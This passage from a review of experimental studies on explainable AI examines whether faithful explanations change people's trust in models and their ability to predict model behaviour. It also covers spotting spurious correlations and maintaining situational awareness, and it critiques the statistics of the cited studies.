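This is a mistake, because highlights with a very low F-score show almost nothing about what the model relied on, so whether they look sensible or silly should make no difference to the verdict. The experts did give the highlights somewhat less weight when the score was low, but they should have discounted them much more. A doctor who behaved this way with a real system would be reassured by a sensible heat map even after learning that it misdescribed the model.

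The score did have some effect on the experts. When doctors saw sensible highlights on an X-ray, a high F-score raised their verdict by 0.82 points, with a p-value of 0.0026, just short of the study's threshold. When the highlights were silly, the score made almost no difference to any expert group. Perhaps experts first check whether an explanation makes sense and consider its reliability only if it does.

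Han and colleagues also conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness, but the evidence for this is thin. In the four relevant comparisons, two for each lay group, a high F-score raised the average verdict by 0.45, 0.80, 0.32 and 0.09 points. Only the 0.80 increase was significant, and it came from doctors looking at butterflies with silly highlights. Neither difference was significant for students looking at X-rays, the case most like a real layperson facing a medical AI.

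The paper has two further statistical problems. It gives the significance threshold as 0.0001, calculated as 0.05 divided by 36 tests, but that division gives about 0.0014. The researchers evidently used the larger figure, because they mark results with p-values of 0.0002 to 0.0008 as significant. The paper also states that the analysis kept only laypeople who had misclassified all four pictures. Someone guessing would do that one time in 16, yet the reported statistics imply that about 20 of the 22 doctors remained in the butterfly comparison. The actual filter was probably looser, so some of these "laypeople" may have known something about the task.

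It is also unclear whether laypeople should recommend a model because its explanation has a high F-score. The score describes the explanation, and all the models supposedly had the same accuracy. If a user can't tell whether the highlighted part of a lung is relevant, knowing that the model used it is no reason to trust the model more. Some participants may have treated the F-score as a grade for the model itself.

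### Explanations that persuade without being faithful

Several researchers have tested explanations that, unlike random highlights, look sensible despite being unfaithful.

Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Unexplainable*, asked 162 people to make eight predictions about the risk of a stroke, rain the next day or whether water was safe to drink. Participants answered, saw the prediction from a system called SAL3, and could then change their answer. SAL3 guessed at random, and the researchers chose cases so that it was right half the time. The only faithful explanation of its predictions would have been that it guessed.

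Half the participants saw only the predictions. The others also saw an explanation that a separate program generated to justify whatever SAL3 had predicted. One explanation stated that 86.36% of people with similar values for "the most influential features" were also at low risk of a stroke. If fewer than 60% of similar cases supported the prediction, the program instead listed facts that, if different, would supposedly have changed it.

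The explanations made people more likely to adopt SAL3's answer when it differed from their own. The odds ratio was 2.18, so if 20% of people would switch without an explanation, about 35% would switch with one. The size of this effect is very uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.04 to 4.56. People who saw explanations were also more confident in their final answers and more likely to agree with the statement "I trust the system".

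The 86.36% was a real statistic about similar people in the data, so the explanation contained some true information about the world even though it was false about the system. A person who knows little about strokes might reasonably give weight to it. The explanation was misleading because the program looked for support for a guess that had already been made and did not report how many cases it had excluded.

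In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) found a more mixed result. They asked 80 people to judge whether ten old Eurovision songs had finished first or last, using the lyrics and a 20-second clip. Participants then saw the verdicts of a fictitious AI that was right half the time. For half of them, the researchers added a rationale that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. One rationale cited a German line about almost being too late as a sign of "determination and perseverance" that would supposedly help the song win.

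People who saw the rationales reported more trust in the AI, with a median score of −0.22 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with −0.55 for those who saw none. But they were slightly less willing to act on the AI's verdicts. Seven of the 40 switched to its answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 in the other group. The people who saw rationales were also more pessimistic about whether the AI could predict the next Eurovision winner.

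None of these differences was statistically significant, and only 31 people answered the trust questionnaire. The group with rationales had also done better before seeing any AI verdicts (70% of answers correct, versus 63% in the other group), so its members had less reason to switch. Invented rationales may have raised stated trust without changing behaviour, or they may have had no effect.

Of the 23 participants who described how plausible the rationales were, most found them at least somewhat plausible. Nobody remarked that some rationales praised the singer's delivery, although participants had learned that the AI used only the artist's name, the country and the lyrics. One participant did notice that rationales for different songs contradicted each other.

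Sadeghi and colleagues propose that explanations matter most when users cannot easily judge the answer for themselves, because they then have to rely on other things, including how convincing the explanation is. Users who can judge the answer will base their trust on how well the system performs. This would fit the results so far. People can read a tweet and decide whether it is offensive, and in that study trust depended mostly on accuracy. Most people have opinions about Eurovision songs, and few switched. Hardly anyone can tell from a list of chemical measurements whether water is safe, so on this account explanations should matter more there.

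However, these studies differ in many other ways, and none of them varied the difficulty of judging the answer. One result from Sadeghi and colleagues also counts against the proposal. They expected explanations to have more influence on people who were unsure of their first answer, but the effect on the odds of switching did not differ significantly between the least and most confident people. With an explanation, the estimated chance of switching rose from about 71% to 87% for the least confident and from about 10% to 14% for the most confident.

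Neither Spillner and colleagues nor Sadeghi and colleagues included a group with faithful explanations. Their studies show what happens when people see an unfaithful explanation instead of none. A faithful explanation might have raised trust as much or more.

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, came closer to a direct comparison. They asked 40 people to answer questions about short passages and, in many cases, highlight the words that supported the answer. New participants then judged whether an AI's answers were right. Some saw the human highlights, while others saw highlights from conservative LRP or integrated gradients, two methods that calculate which words influenced a language model. The researchers told all the new participants that the highlights came from the AI.

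People made the human highlights without reference to the model, so those highlights could not have been faithful to it. The machine highlights came from the model's own calculations, but the researchers did not test how faithful they were. The two kinds overlapped by only about 16% to 24%, depending on the method and on whether the human and the AI had both answered correctly.

Participants rated the human highlights as more helpful than integrated gradients, by 1.2 points out of 5. But they did not report significantly more trust in the AI, and the kind of highlight made no significant difference to how often they judged its answers correctly. They were right 72% of the time with human highlights, 81% with integrated gradients, 73% with conservative LRP and 79% with no highlights. With only 15 or 16 people in each group, the study could have missed moderate differences in trust or accuracy.

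Across the groups, people who trusted the AI more did worse, with a correlation of −0.38. This is partly because the study was designed so that half of the AI's answers were wrong. Participants accepted 95% of the right answers but caught only 52% of the wrong ones. Almost all their mistakes came from believing the AI too readily, so suspicion tended to help. If the AI had nearly always been right, suspicion would have made people do worse.

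Pafla and colleagues suggest that people judge highlights by looking for the words they would have chosen themselves. They call this "explanation confirmation bias" and admit that, while preparing the study, they were pleased when a method highlighted the words they expected and frustrated when it didn't. The experts in the study by Han and colleagues behaved similarly. This bias would favour plausible explanations over faithful ones whenever the model used unexpected words.

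The bail experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani is the clearest example of trust changing while measured fidelity barely changes. The imitations that hid the model's use of race and gender would have met a 95% fidelity requirement, and they led most of the law students to trust the model. The model's real rules were the most faithful explanation but produced the least trust, with good reason, because they revealed its use of race and gender, which the students objected to.

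### Expectation violation

Several of these results fit a theory that people lose trust in a system when it does something they did not expect, because trust is partly an expectation. Psychologists call such a surprise an expectation violation. An explanation could cause one by showing that the system reached an acceptable answer in a strange way.

Papenmeier and colleagues use this idea to explain why highlights lowered trust in their best model. In their view, users assume that software reasons as a person would. A label without highlights doesn't challenge that assumption, especially when the label is right. Faithful highlights can, because the network has learned statistical patterns and may rely on words that look irrelevant to a person. Random highlights also challenge it. Users of the 76% model saw wrong labels as well, and the researchers suggest that faithful highlights offset the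 surprise by hinting at what had gone wrong. They did not measure what users expected, so this explanation remains a guess.

If the theory is right, the effect of faithfulness on trust depends on the model. A faithful explanation of the X-ray network that relied on the word "portable" would surprise a doctor and lower trust, as it should. A faithful explanation of a network that based its predictions on the lungs would maintain or raise trust. An unfaithful but plausible explanation would preserve trust in both networks. Averaging over many models could then show no effect of faithfulness on trust, even if faithful explanations helped people judge which models to trust, as their supporters hope.

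The theory could also fail in a harmful way if a model is accurate for sound but unfamiliar reasons, such as a pattern in an image that doctors have not learned to look for. A faithful explanation would then lower trust in a model that deserves it.

*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) measured expectation violation directly. In the experiment, 218 people read the CVs of six applicants and rated how well each suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk. They also saw a suitability score for each applicant that supposedly came from an algorithm. Three scores were accurate, judged by the ratings of six graduate students in a pilot study. The researchers set the other three 40% too low. After rating each applicant, participants reported how far they agreed that the algorithm had "returned a value that I expected".

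Half of the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five features, such as final grade and English skills, had affected the score. When the score was too low, the chart was wrong in the same direction. For example, it showed that the final grade had strongly lowered the score of an applicant whose CV listed an above-average grade. The researchers hoped that people would notice the contradiction between the chart and the CV and reject the score.

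Inaccurate scores violated people's expectations more than accurate ones, by 0.62 points on a five-point scale. People whose expectations were violated considered the algorithm less competent and trusted it less. In the statistical model, violated expectations accounted for the whole effect of accuracy on trust and perceived competence, and for part of its effect on how far people departed from the algorithm's score.

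This result calls for caution because the item about expectations may measure disagreement with the score. Someone who has read a strong CV and then sees a low score will almost automatically report that the score was unexpected. In that case, the finding is that people trust an algorithm less when they disagree with it. The researchers also asked about trust and expectations at the same point, so the data cannot show which came first. In the plan they registered before the study, perceived competence was the link between accuracy and trust. They replaced it with expectation violation while writing the paper because they thought that made more theoretical sense.

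The charts did not work as the researchers had hoped. They did not make inaccurate scores more surprising, and people who saw them stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than people who saw no charts. When the scores were accurate, the charts made little difference. People who saw charts also felt they understood the algorithm better (an average of 3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.58 without charts).

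The experiment varied the accuracy of the scores and the presence of charts, but not faithfulness, and there was no real model for the charts to describe. Still, the charts for the low scores looked like faithful explanations of a badly flawed model. They showed the flaw beside a CV that contradicted it. Participants seem to have read the negative bars as reasons for the low score, not as signs that the algorithm had made a mistake.

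## Whether faithful explanations help people predict a model and find its faults

An explanation that leaves trust unchanged could still help people understand how a model works. Researchers test this with two kinds of task. In the first, people study some of a model's outputs and explanations, then predict its output for a new input. In the second, they have to notice that the model is wrong or relies on the wrong evidence. After a week with the pneumonia software, our doctor might be asked to predict its score for a healthy patient with a portable X-ray (the first task), or to decide whether the hospital should use the software at all (the second).

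Predicting a model's behavior and finding its faults are tasks with right answers, unlike questionnaires about trust. Some explanations helped people a great deal with these tasks, but more faithful explanations were not reliably more helpful.

### Truthful explanations and complete explanations

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues varied the faithfulness and completeness of explanations separately. They built a music recommender that found artists popular with similar listeners. It then chose songs by combining the votes of 100 decision trees, which used features such as tempo and loudness. Each of 17 participants listened to up to eight recommended songs, read explanations on paper, and said why they thought the software had picked each song.

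The researchers called faithfulness "soundness". The most faithful explanations showed some of the actual trees. A middle version showed one tree that imitated all 100, and the least faithful version showed an imitation that used a single feature. The more complete explanations showed more of the similar listeners and the software's confidence in each song, and the most complete ones added a flow chart of the whole process.

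The researchers scored each person's mental model from 0 to 10, based on correct statements minus incorrect ones. People given highly faithful and highly complete explanations got three of the four best scores. The group given complete but unfaithful explanations had the second-highest average, while people given faithful but incomplete explanations scored among the worst. Kulesza and colleagues conclude that completeness mattered more than faithfulness.

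Faithfulness had a drawback because the real trees were complicated. People who saw them looked at the flow chart or its equivalent pages less often, and fewer of them understood how the software chose artists. They also expressed more doubts and unanswered questions, an average of 7.0 per person compared with 3.3 for the others.

But faithfulness seemed to help when the explanations were complete. The two groups with the most complete explanations differed only in faithfulness, and the group that saw the real trees did better. People who saw only one feature per song had little chance of learning that the software combined several.

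Each group had only four or five people, so a single unusual participant could have changed the ranking. The scoring may also have favoured the more complete explanations, because participants could earn credit by repeating facts from the extra pages. They did not have to predict which new songs the software would choose.

Some participants noticed that the one-feature explanations were odd. One said of loudness, "I'm really not understanding why it keeps going back to that." The three lowest ratings of trust in the explanations came from the group that saw these explanations. But the group rated them as slightly less complete than truthful, when they were actually more complete than truthful. These participants seem to have sensed a problem without being able to identify it.

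### When the explanation is the model itself

If a model is simple enough, researchers can show people the model itself, which leaves no doubt that the explanation is faithful. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) did this in four experiments with 3,800 participants in total. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that multiplied each feature by a fixed number and added up the results.

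The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some saw a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. Within each group, some saw the formula and others saw only which features the model used. Another group had no model. The researchers chose apartments that both models gave the same rounded price, so the main comparisons differed only in what people saw. After ten practice apartments, participants with a model guessed its price for each new apartment, saw its actual output, and then gave their own estimate of the apartment's price.

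People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the price the model would predict, while those who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst, behind even those who saw no formula. The average errors of the two groups that saw a formula differed by $129,000, or about 11% of the average apartment price. Both displays were completely faithful, so the difference must have another cause, most likely the amount of arithmetic, since few people can add up eight terms in their heads.

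Understanding the two-feature model did not make people follow it more. On ordinary apartments, their estimates were about as close to the model's prices as those of people who saw the eight-feature model without a formula. The same was true in the second and third experiments.

The researchers also tested whether people would catch a large error. Both models added $350,000 for every bathroom, so they priced a small one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at $1.5 million, which was far too high. People who saw a formula corrected this price less than people who did not. With the two-feature formula, their average estimate was $1.48 million, almost the same as the model's.

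| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Did people who saw the formula correct the error less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original design | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices were a tenth as high | Yes |
| 3 | 999 | People estimated every price before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4, without a warning | 397 | People did not guess the model's price first | Yes |
| 4, with a warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual layout | No significant difference |

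Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. One is that people who could not see the formula wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout. They therefore guessed that it would predict a lower price, and this guess stayed on the screen while they made their own estimate. The lower guess may have kept them from following the model's mistake.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because the fourth experiment removed the guessing step and the difference remained. The researchers also suggest that the formula distracted people from the apartment. The effect of the warning fits this idea, but the two-feature formula contained very few numbers, and the researchers did not track what people looked at. Perhaps seeing the calculation also made the price seem justified.

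This counts against Rudin's claim that a flaw like the X-ray network's reliance on the word "portable" would never go unnoticed in an interpretable model. Participants could see the excessive value the model gave a bathroom, but they still accepted the result unless something drew their attention to the layout. However, they were laypeople doing a short online task, and nobody had asked them to audit the model. The researchers used the visible formula to design apartments that would make the model fail, so a readable model can help someone who is looking for faults.

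### Finding a fault without knowing what it is

The X-ray network is a harder case because its users may not suspect that the type of machine matters. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied faults of this kind in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. A spurious correlation is a pattern in the training data that helps a model get the right answer but has no meaningful connection to the task. The researchers created some by, for example, adding a hospital tag to every training X-ray from one age group.

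The researchers then checked whether each model had learned the false clue. They counted a model as faulty if adding the clue to other images made it switch to the associated answer more than 85% of the time. A sound model had to switch less than 10% of the time.

In the user study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, judged models that identified dog breeds. The researchers warned some participants about possible false clues. One group saw only the model's predictions. The other three saw heat maps, the training images that had most influenced the model, or concept scores, which measure how much the output depends on a chosen feature. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

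| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The only group that clearly rejected the faulty model was the one that received a warning and saw concept scores. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations can expose a visible false clue only if the user already knows what it is.

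The ratings suggest a slightly different reading, since with heat maps or concept scores the median was one point lower for the faulty model than for the sound one, whether or not people had been warned. For people with concept scores, the warning lowered both medians by a point. It may have made these people more suspicious in general without helping them tell good models from bad ones. Medians on a five-point scale are crude, so the full ratings could show a larger change.

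The explanations also differed in how faithful they were. In separate computer tests, heat maps often highlighted a visible tag even when the model was sound and did not use it. A user who trusted such a map might reject a good model. Concept scores gave fewer false alarms, which could be one reason they worked better. They also describe the clue in words, whereas users of a heat map have to decide whether a bright patch matters. But someone has to choose which concepts to test, so concept scores would reveal the reliance on "portable" only if someone had thought to check for it.

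Neither heat maps nor concept scores reliably revealed that a model relied on a blurred background, even when the researchers knew that it did. Blur is hard to show on a heat map because it has no distinct shape to highlight.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. According to its subtitle, some post-hoc explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown false clues, and the paper proposes a way to score how well explanation methods could help detect them. But even if an explanation contains enough information to reveal a fault, people may not notice the fault.

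People may spot a single bad answer more easily than a flaw in the whole model. In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020) asked 90 people to predict whether a model would correctly answer questions about photographs. On some trials, most participants saw explanations before predicting, such as a map of the parts of the photograph the model attended to or a list of relevant objects. After predicting, participants saw the model's answer and the correct one.

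Explanations improved people's predictions overall, but the improvement was statistically significant only for questions that the model got wrong. This makes sense, because people can expect a wrong answer when the question is about a skateboard and the map highlights a tree. However, some of the explanations included descriptions written by people rather than by the model. The reported p-values may also be too small, because the test assumes that every prediction is independent, but participants made more than 100 predictions each on average.

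### Explanations that cover the question

Heat maps may fail because they leave out what people need to know. For example, a network might be able to recognise a goldfinch from either its head or its wing alone. A heat map that highlights both does not show whether the network would still recognise the bird if a branch hid its head.

In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) designed "structured attention graphs" to show this. Their program divides a photograph into 49 squares and searches for small groups of squares that, on their own, keep the network's confidence at 90% or more of its original level. The graph displays up to three of these groups and, below each one, how the network's confidence changes as the program removes squares one at a time.

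The researchers tested the graphs on 60 engineering students. For each of ten photographs, participants saw two versions with different parts hidden and chose the one they thought the network would more confidently give the original label. Someone guessing would get five right on average. Students with graphs got 8.6 right, compared with 5.4 and 5.3 for students with two standard kinds of heat map. Students with graphs were also more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, which was not true of students with heat maps.

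This is a very large benefit, but it does not show that the graphs were more faithful. Each graph showed the network's measured confidence for partly hidden photographs, and the questions were about other partly hidden versions of the same photographs. The graphs therefore gave students almost exactly the information they needed. The study did not test whether students could predict the network's response to a new photograph.

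Participants could also click on an answer to highlight the relevant parts of the graph. To test how much this feature helped, the researchers gave 20 more students graphs they could not click on. These students did worse than those with the full version but still significantly better than those with heat maps. Another 20 could click but saw only the top row of the graph, without the effects of removing squares. They also did worse than students with the full version.

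The graphs took longer to use. That may be acceptable for an engineer investigating a model, but a doctor with patients waiting might not have time. The extra detail in the graphs helped people predict the model, whereas extra detail made their predictions worse with the apartment prices. The graphs showed the effect of each removal, while people using the eight-feature formula had to do the calculation themselves.

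### Do faithfulness scores predict which explanations help?

Developers often choose between explanation methods by running automatic tests of faithfulness. This is a sensible shortcut only if the methods that score well also help people.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether explanations help people predict a model, using 1,150 participants recruited online. Participants studied 15 images along with an image classifier's predictions, in three batches of five. Some also saw heat maps made by one of six explanation methods, and some saw none. A control group saw maps that highlighted visually striking areas and were unrelated to the classifier. After each batch, participants predicted the classifier's output for seven new images without any explanations.

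In the first of three tasks, the classifier distinguished huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, it distinguished two families of leaves that look alike to most people. The third used photographs of two kinds of fox that the classifier often confused. The table shows how often participants correctly predicted the classifier's output, averaged over the three tests, for the two control conditions and three of the six methods.

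| Heat map during study | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Unrelated to the classifier | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Saliency | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |

The best heat maps improved predictions by 20 percentage points for huskies and wolves and by about 10 for leaves. No method helped with foxes. The unrelated maps did not help much on any task, so simply seeing a heat map does not explain the benefit.

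The husky result also qualifies the finding that people need to know about a fault in advance. Participants who saw Grad-CAM maps became much better at predicting the output of a classifier that relied on the background. But the conditions were favourable, because every photograph had a background and half of the examples showed the classifier making a mistake. A doctor who sees few healthy patients with portable X-rays would have much less to learn from. Participants also did not have to say what was wrong with the classifier or decide whether to use it.

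Colin and colleagues then compared each method's usefulness with its faithfulness score on a deletion test. They found only a weak, possibly negative relationship. On the two tasks where heat maps helped, the least useful methods were among those with the best faithfulness scores.

Faithfulness may still matter, since maps based on the classifier helped on two tasks while maps unrelated to it did not. But the result suggests that once a map has some connection to the model, a better deletion score is a poor guide to whether it will help. This conclusion rests on only six methods per task. Deletion tests also have flaws, including a bias towards methods that remove parts of the image in the same way as the test.

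The visual similarity of the highlighted areas in the two classes was a better predictor. Colin and colleagues argue that heat maps show people where to look but not what to look for. If a classifier relies on the ears to distinguish two kinds of fox, for example, a heat map can highlight the ears but cannot show whether their length, shape or colour matters. A more faithful heat map would have the same limitation.

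Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, reached a similar conclusion using a different measure. They asked 320 people to judge whether a classifier had labelled photographs correctly, then compared people's accuracy with three automatic scores for the heat maps. The correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

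These scores measure how well a heat map overlaps with a box that a person has drawn around the object. This overlap is closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness, because the classifier may have relied on the background. The weak correlations therefore show that highlighting the expected object does little to help people judge a label, but they don't show whether faithfulness helps.

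Another comparison in the study is more informative about faithfulness, because one group saw heat maps that did not depend on the classifier. These maps came from a program that finds the main object in a photograph. On a mixture of everyday images, this group judged 72.1% of the labels correctly, compared with 72.6% for people who saw Grad-CAM maps of the classifier and 72.4% for people who saw only its confidence score. For dog breeds, the figures were 61.7%, 60.6% and 61.7%, in the same order.

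Grad-CAM was thus no better than a map that could not have been faithful, although it had helped people predict the biased husky classifier. The tasks probably explain the difference, since people need to learn about a classifier that relies on snow to predict its output, but can decide whether a photograph shows a particular bird mostly by looking at the bird.

These experiments date from 2013 to 2022, and most used image classifiers or simple formulas that are far less capable than current AI systems. More recent evidence does not settle whether their results still hold. In Pafla and colleagues' 2024 experiment with a language model, highlights calculated from the model did not significantly improve people's judgements of its answers, which fits the older pattern. Mayne and colleagues' 2026 results on written explanations are more encouraging, but their study did not test people, who may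 tire of long explanations or get distracted.

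## Situational awareness, workload and team performance

In most experiments that asked people to predict a model's behavior, the input did not change while they studied the explanation. A ship's officer or a person in an automated car has to understand a system while the situation keeps changing, often alongside other work.

Explanations can improve situational awareness in these conditions. When people could see more of what a system was doing and why, they usually answered more questions about it correctly. They did not always do the task better, and some experienced people became slower. The experiments mostly compared explanations with no explanations, or long explanations with short ones, so they provide little evidence about the effects of faithfulness.

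### How SAGAT works

Mica Endsley, who wrote the standard definition of situational awareness, also devised a widely used test of it, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) shows how researchers could use SAGAT to test explanations of AI, with the example of an engineer who supervises a robotic rover on another planet.

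To work out what the engineer needs to know, the researchers list the engineer's goals, the decisions each goal involves, and the information each decision requires. They then turn this information into factual questions. A perception question might be about the rover's current battery level, a comprehension question about how much power the rover needs to reach its next stop, and a projection question about whether the battery will last through the drive and the scientific work there.

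Next, the engineer runs a simulated mission. At random moments, the researchers freeze the simulation, blank the display and ask some of the questions, so the engineer has to answer from memory. Afterwards, they mark the answers against what was true in the simulation at each freeze.

SAGAT measures what people know, whereas a questionnaire might only measure how well informed they feel. But pausing the task to ask questions can distract and stress people, and those who have already seen the questions may start watching for the answers.

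The test also needs known correct answers, which are easy to get for a battery level but hard to get for the reasons behind a black-box model's output. For example, if researchers don't know that an X-ray network relies on the word "portable", they can't grade a doctor's answer about what drove the network's score.

### Awareness of the machine and awareness of the world

A person can know a lot about an AI system without knowing much about the situation around it. Sanneman and Shah treat awareness of the AI's behaviour as one part of a person's overall awareness, which also includes the environment and other people. Endsley (2023), in *Supporting Human-AI Teams*, similarly distinguishes awareness of the task, of the AI agent and of the teamwork between person and AI.

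Explanations mainly improve awareness of the AI, and reading them takes attention away from everything else. A doctor who spends half a minute interpreting a heat map may learn something about the model but fail to notice that the patient's breathing has worsened. Sanneman and Shah warn that too much information can confuse people, and that a busy person may miss an explanation.

Sanneman and Shah's framework, SAFE-AI, matches explanations to Endsley's three levels of situational awareness: what the system did, why it did it, and what it will do next or would do in other circumstances. Each person should receive only the information their job requires, so the rover's engineer and the mission's scientist would get different explanations. The framework is a proposal, and its levels concern the content of explanations, not their faithfulness, but Sanneman and Shah suggest that a system should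 report to users both how well it explains itself and how well it does its main task.

Designers can also display information about the world instead of the machine's reasoning. In *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025), people guided a robot through a mock disaster site while solving puzzles about 3D shapes. In one of two five-minute trials, the screen also displayed scores for radiation, noise in the robot's laser sensor, and signs of human activity. With these scores, the 14 people in the analysis reported less workload, reacted faster to changes and trusted their own awareness of the situation more.

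These results are tentative. A warning sound accompanied rising scores and could have caused the faster reactions by itself. The researchers also compared 12 outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, and none of the three benefits would have been significant under a standard correction. They did not test awareness with factual questions.

### A Minecraft robot that displays its rules

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2021) tested both situational awareness and performance. A human and a robot had to build a house from 89 pieces in the video game Minecraft. The robot could gather wood and stone and make some items, but only the human could build. They could not talk, and they shared materials through a chest.

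The robot followed two small decision trees that the researchers wrote by hand. It used the first to infer what the human was doing and the second to choose its own next job, based on that inference and facts such as how much wood was in the chest. The researchers replaced the second tree as the house progressed.

People saw one of three displays. The first had no explanation. The second showed short status messages, such as "Human is Building" and "Chop Birch Wood". The third showed the robot's actual decision trees, with the current path highlighted. With every display, people could also see the game from the robot's point of view.

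In the first study, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display. The game stopped every two minutes for a SAGAT test with three multiple-choice questions at each level. The table compares the two kinds of explanation with no explanation.

| Level | Example of what people were asked | Status messages | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | What the robot is doing now | No significant difference | No significant difference |
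| Comprehension | Whether the robot considers how much wood is in the chest | Better | Better |
| Projection | What the robot will do next if the human repeats the current action | No significant difference | Better |

The trees also improved comprehension significantly more than the status messages did, partly because they contained much of the information covered by the comprehension questions. People still had to read and remember it, though.

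The comprehension and projection questions were all about the robot, so the trees improved awareness of the robot. Some perception questions were about the world, such as how many stone blocks were on the house. Perception scores did not fall significantly, so there is no sign that the trees distracted people from the building site. However, these people were only watching, and someone who also has to gather stone and build has less attention to spare.

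In the second study, 30 people with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience played the game themselves. Each person built the house once alone and then three times with the robot, once with each display. They believed they were working with three different robots, but the robot followed the same rules each time. The explanations covered both the robot's inference about the human and its choice of job for half of the players, and only its choice of job for the other half.

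The times for building alone fell into two clusters, so the researchers called the 17 faster players experts and the 13 slower ones novices. Novices finished the house sooner with status messages than with decision trees or no explanation, and the trees did not significantly help them. Experts took longer with explanations than without them. They also did worse when the display included the robot's inference about the human.

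The display that produced the best awareness in the first study did not make anyone faster in the second. Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts lost more time reading the explanations than they gained from understanding the robot. The robot's behaviour may already have matched the experts' expectations, since the researchers had designed it to be cooperative.

This explanation is plausible, but the second study did not measure awareness because the researchers did not want to interrupt the players. Experts may have lost track of the building site or just spent time reading. A workload questionnaire found no significant differences between the displays, which does not support the idea that the trees overloaded people. But the study was small and could have missed a moderate difference.

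The results for experts are also statistically fragile. Both have p-values of about 0.04, and the researchers divided players into experts and novices only after looking at their building times. Different players used the fuller and simpler displays, so a few slow players could have affected the comparison.

Players nevertheless rated the robot as more intelligent and a better teammate with the trees than with no explanation. Players whose display covered only the choice of job also trusted it more. Experts and novices gave similar ratings, so experts apparently thought better of the robot when it came with explanations that slowed them down. A company that chose a display by surveying its users could therefore pick one that slows its expert users down.

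Both displays were faithful to the robot's rules. The status messages reported the outcomes of the trees, and the trees also showed the conditions that led to those outcomes. The study therefore varied how complete the explanations were and how much people had to read, but not faithfulness.

### Explanations in automated cars

Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou (2022) recruited 340 US drivers online for *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*. The drivers watched six videos in which an automated car did something unexpected, such as braking suddenly before a pedestrian appeared from behind a bus.

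Most participants saw an explanation before the car acted. When the car detected a pedestrian, the shortest version was "Running pedestrian detected". A longer version added that the pedestrian intended to cross the street, and the longest also gave a 90% risk of hitting them. Some participants also heard the explanation, and a control group received none.

Each video paused partway through for three SAGAT questions. In a practice video with a different pedestrian, participants had to say which road user was in front of the car (perception), what in the situation had called for attention (comprehension), and what might require extra attention or intervention next (projection).

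All three versions of the explanation raised situational awareness scores compared with the control group. The effect was large, with explanation type accounting for about a quarter of the variation in scores. The three versions did not differ significantly, but the published scores combine all three levels of awareness, so the versions could still have differed at one level.

The explanations may have given away some answers. In the practice video, one answer option for the comprehension question was "Pedestrian's intention to cross the street", nearly the same as the explanation in the later video. The setting was also easy, because the videos lasted 30 to 45 seconds and participants had no other task, whereas people in a real automated car might be looking at their phones.

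Trust and workload followed a different pattern from awareness. People trusted the car most when they received the middle version, which described what the car had detected and how it interpreted the scene. They also reported more workload with this version than with the shortest version or no explanation. The longest version did not have the same effect, so the amount of text cannot fully explain this. Avetisyan and colleagues suggest that the middle version made people interpret the scene more actively, and that the risk estimate in the longest version was redundant.

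They also describe an earlier driving study by Koo and colleagues (2015) in which a car braked automatically to avoid an obstacle. Drivers told only what the car was doing drove worse, because they tried to take back control without understanding why it had braked. The safest drivers were those told both what the car was doing and why, but they also had the highest workload.

The pedestrian example also shows why awareness of the world may not depend on faithfulness. Suppose a car brakes because it has mistaken a shadow for an obstacle, but its display shows that it has detected a pedestrian, and there really is one. The explanation is unfaithful, but it would still alert the driver to the pedestrian. Awareness of the road depends on whether the explanation is correct. Faithfulness would matter more for predicting whether the car will brake for the next shadow.

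### Transparent displays for trained operators

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have also written about "agent transparency", meaning displays that show a system's plans, reasons and forecasts in real time. In a talk on *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, Endsley argues that these displays support situational awareness better than explainable AI does.

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), from the US Army Research Laboratory, proposed an influential model of transparency with three levels. The first level covers the system's current actions and plans, the second covers its reasoning, and the third covers predicted outcomes and their uncertainty.

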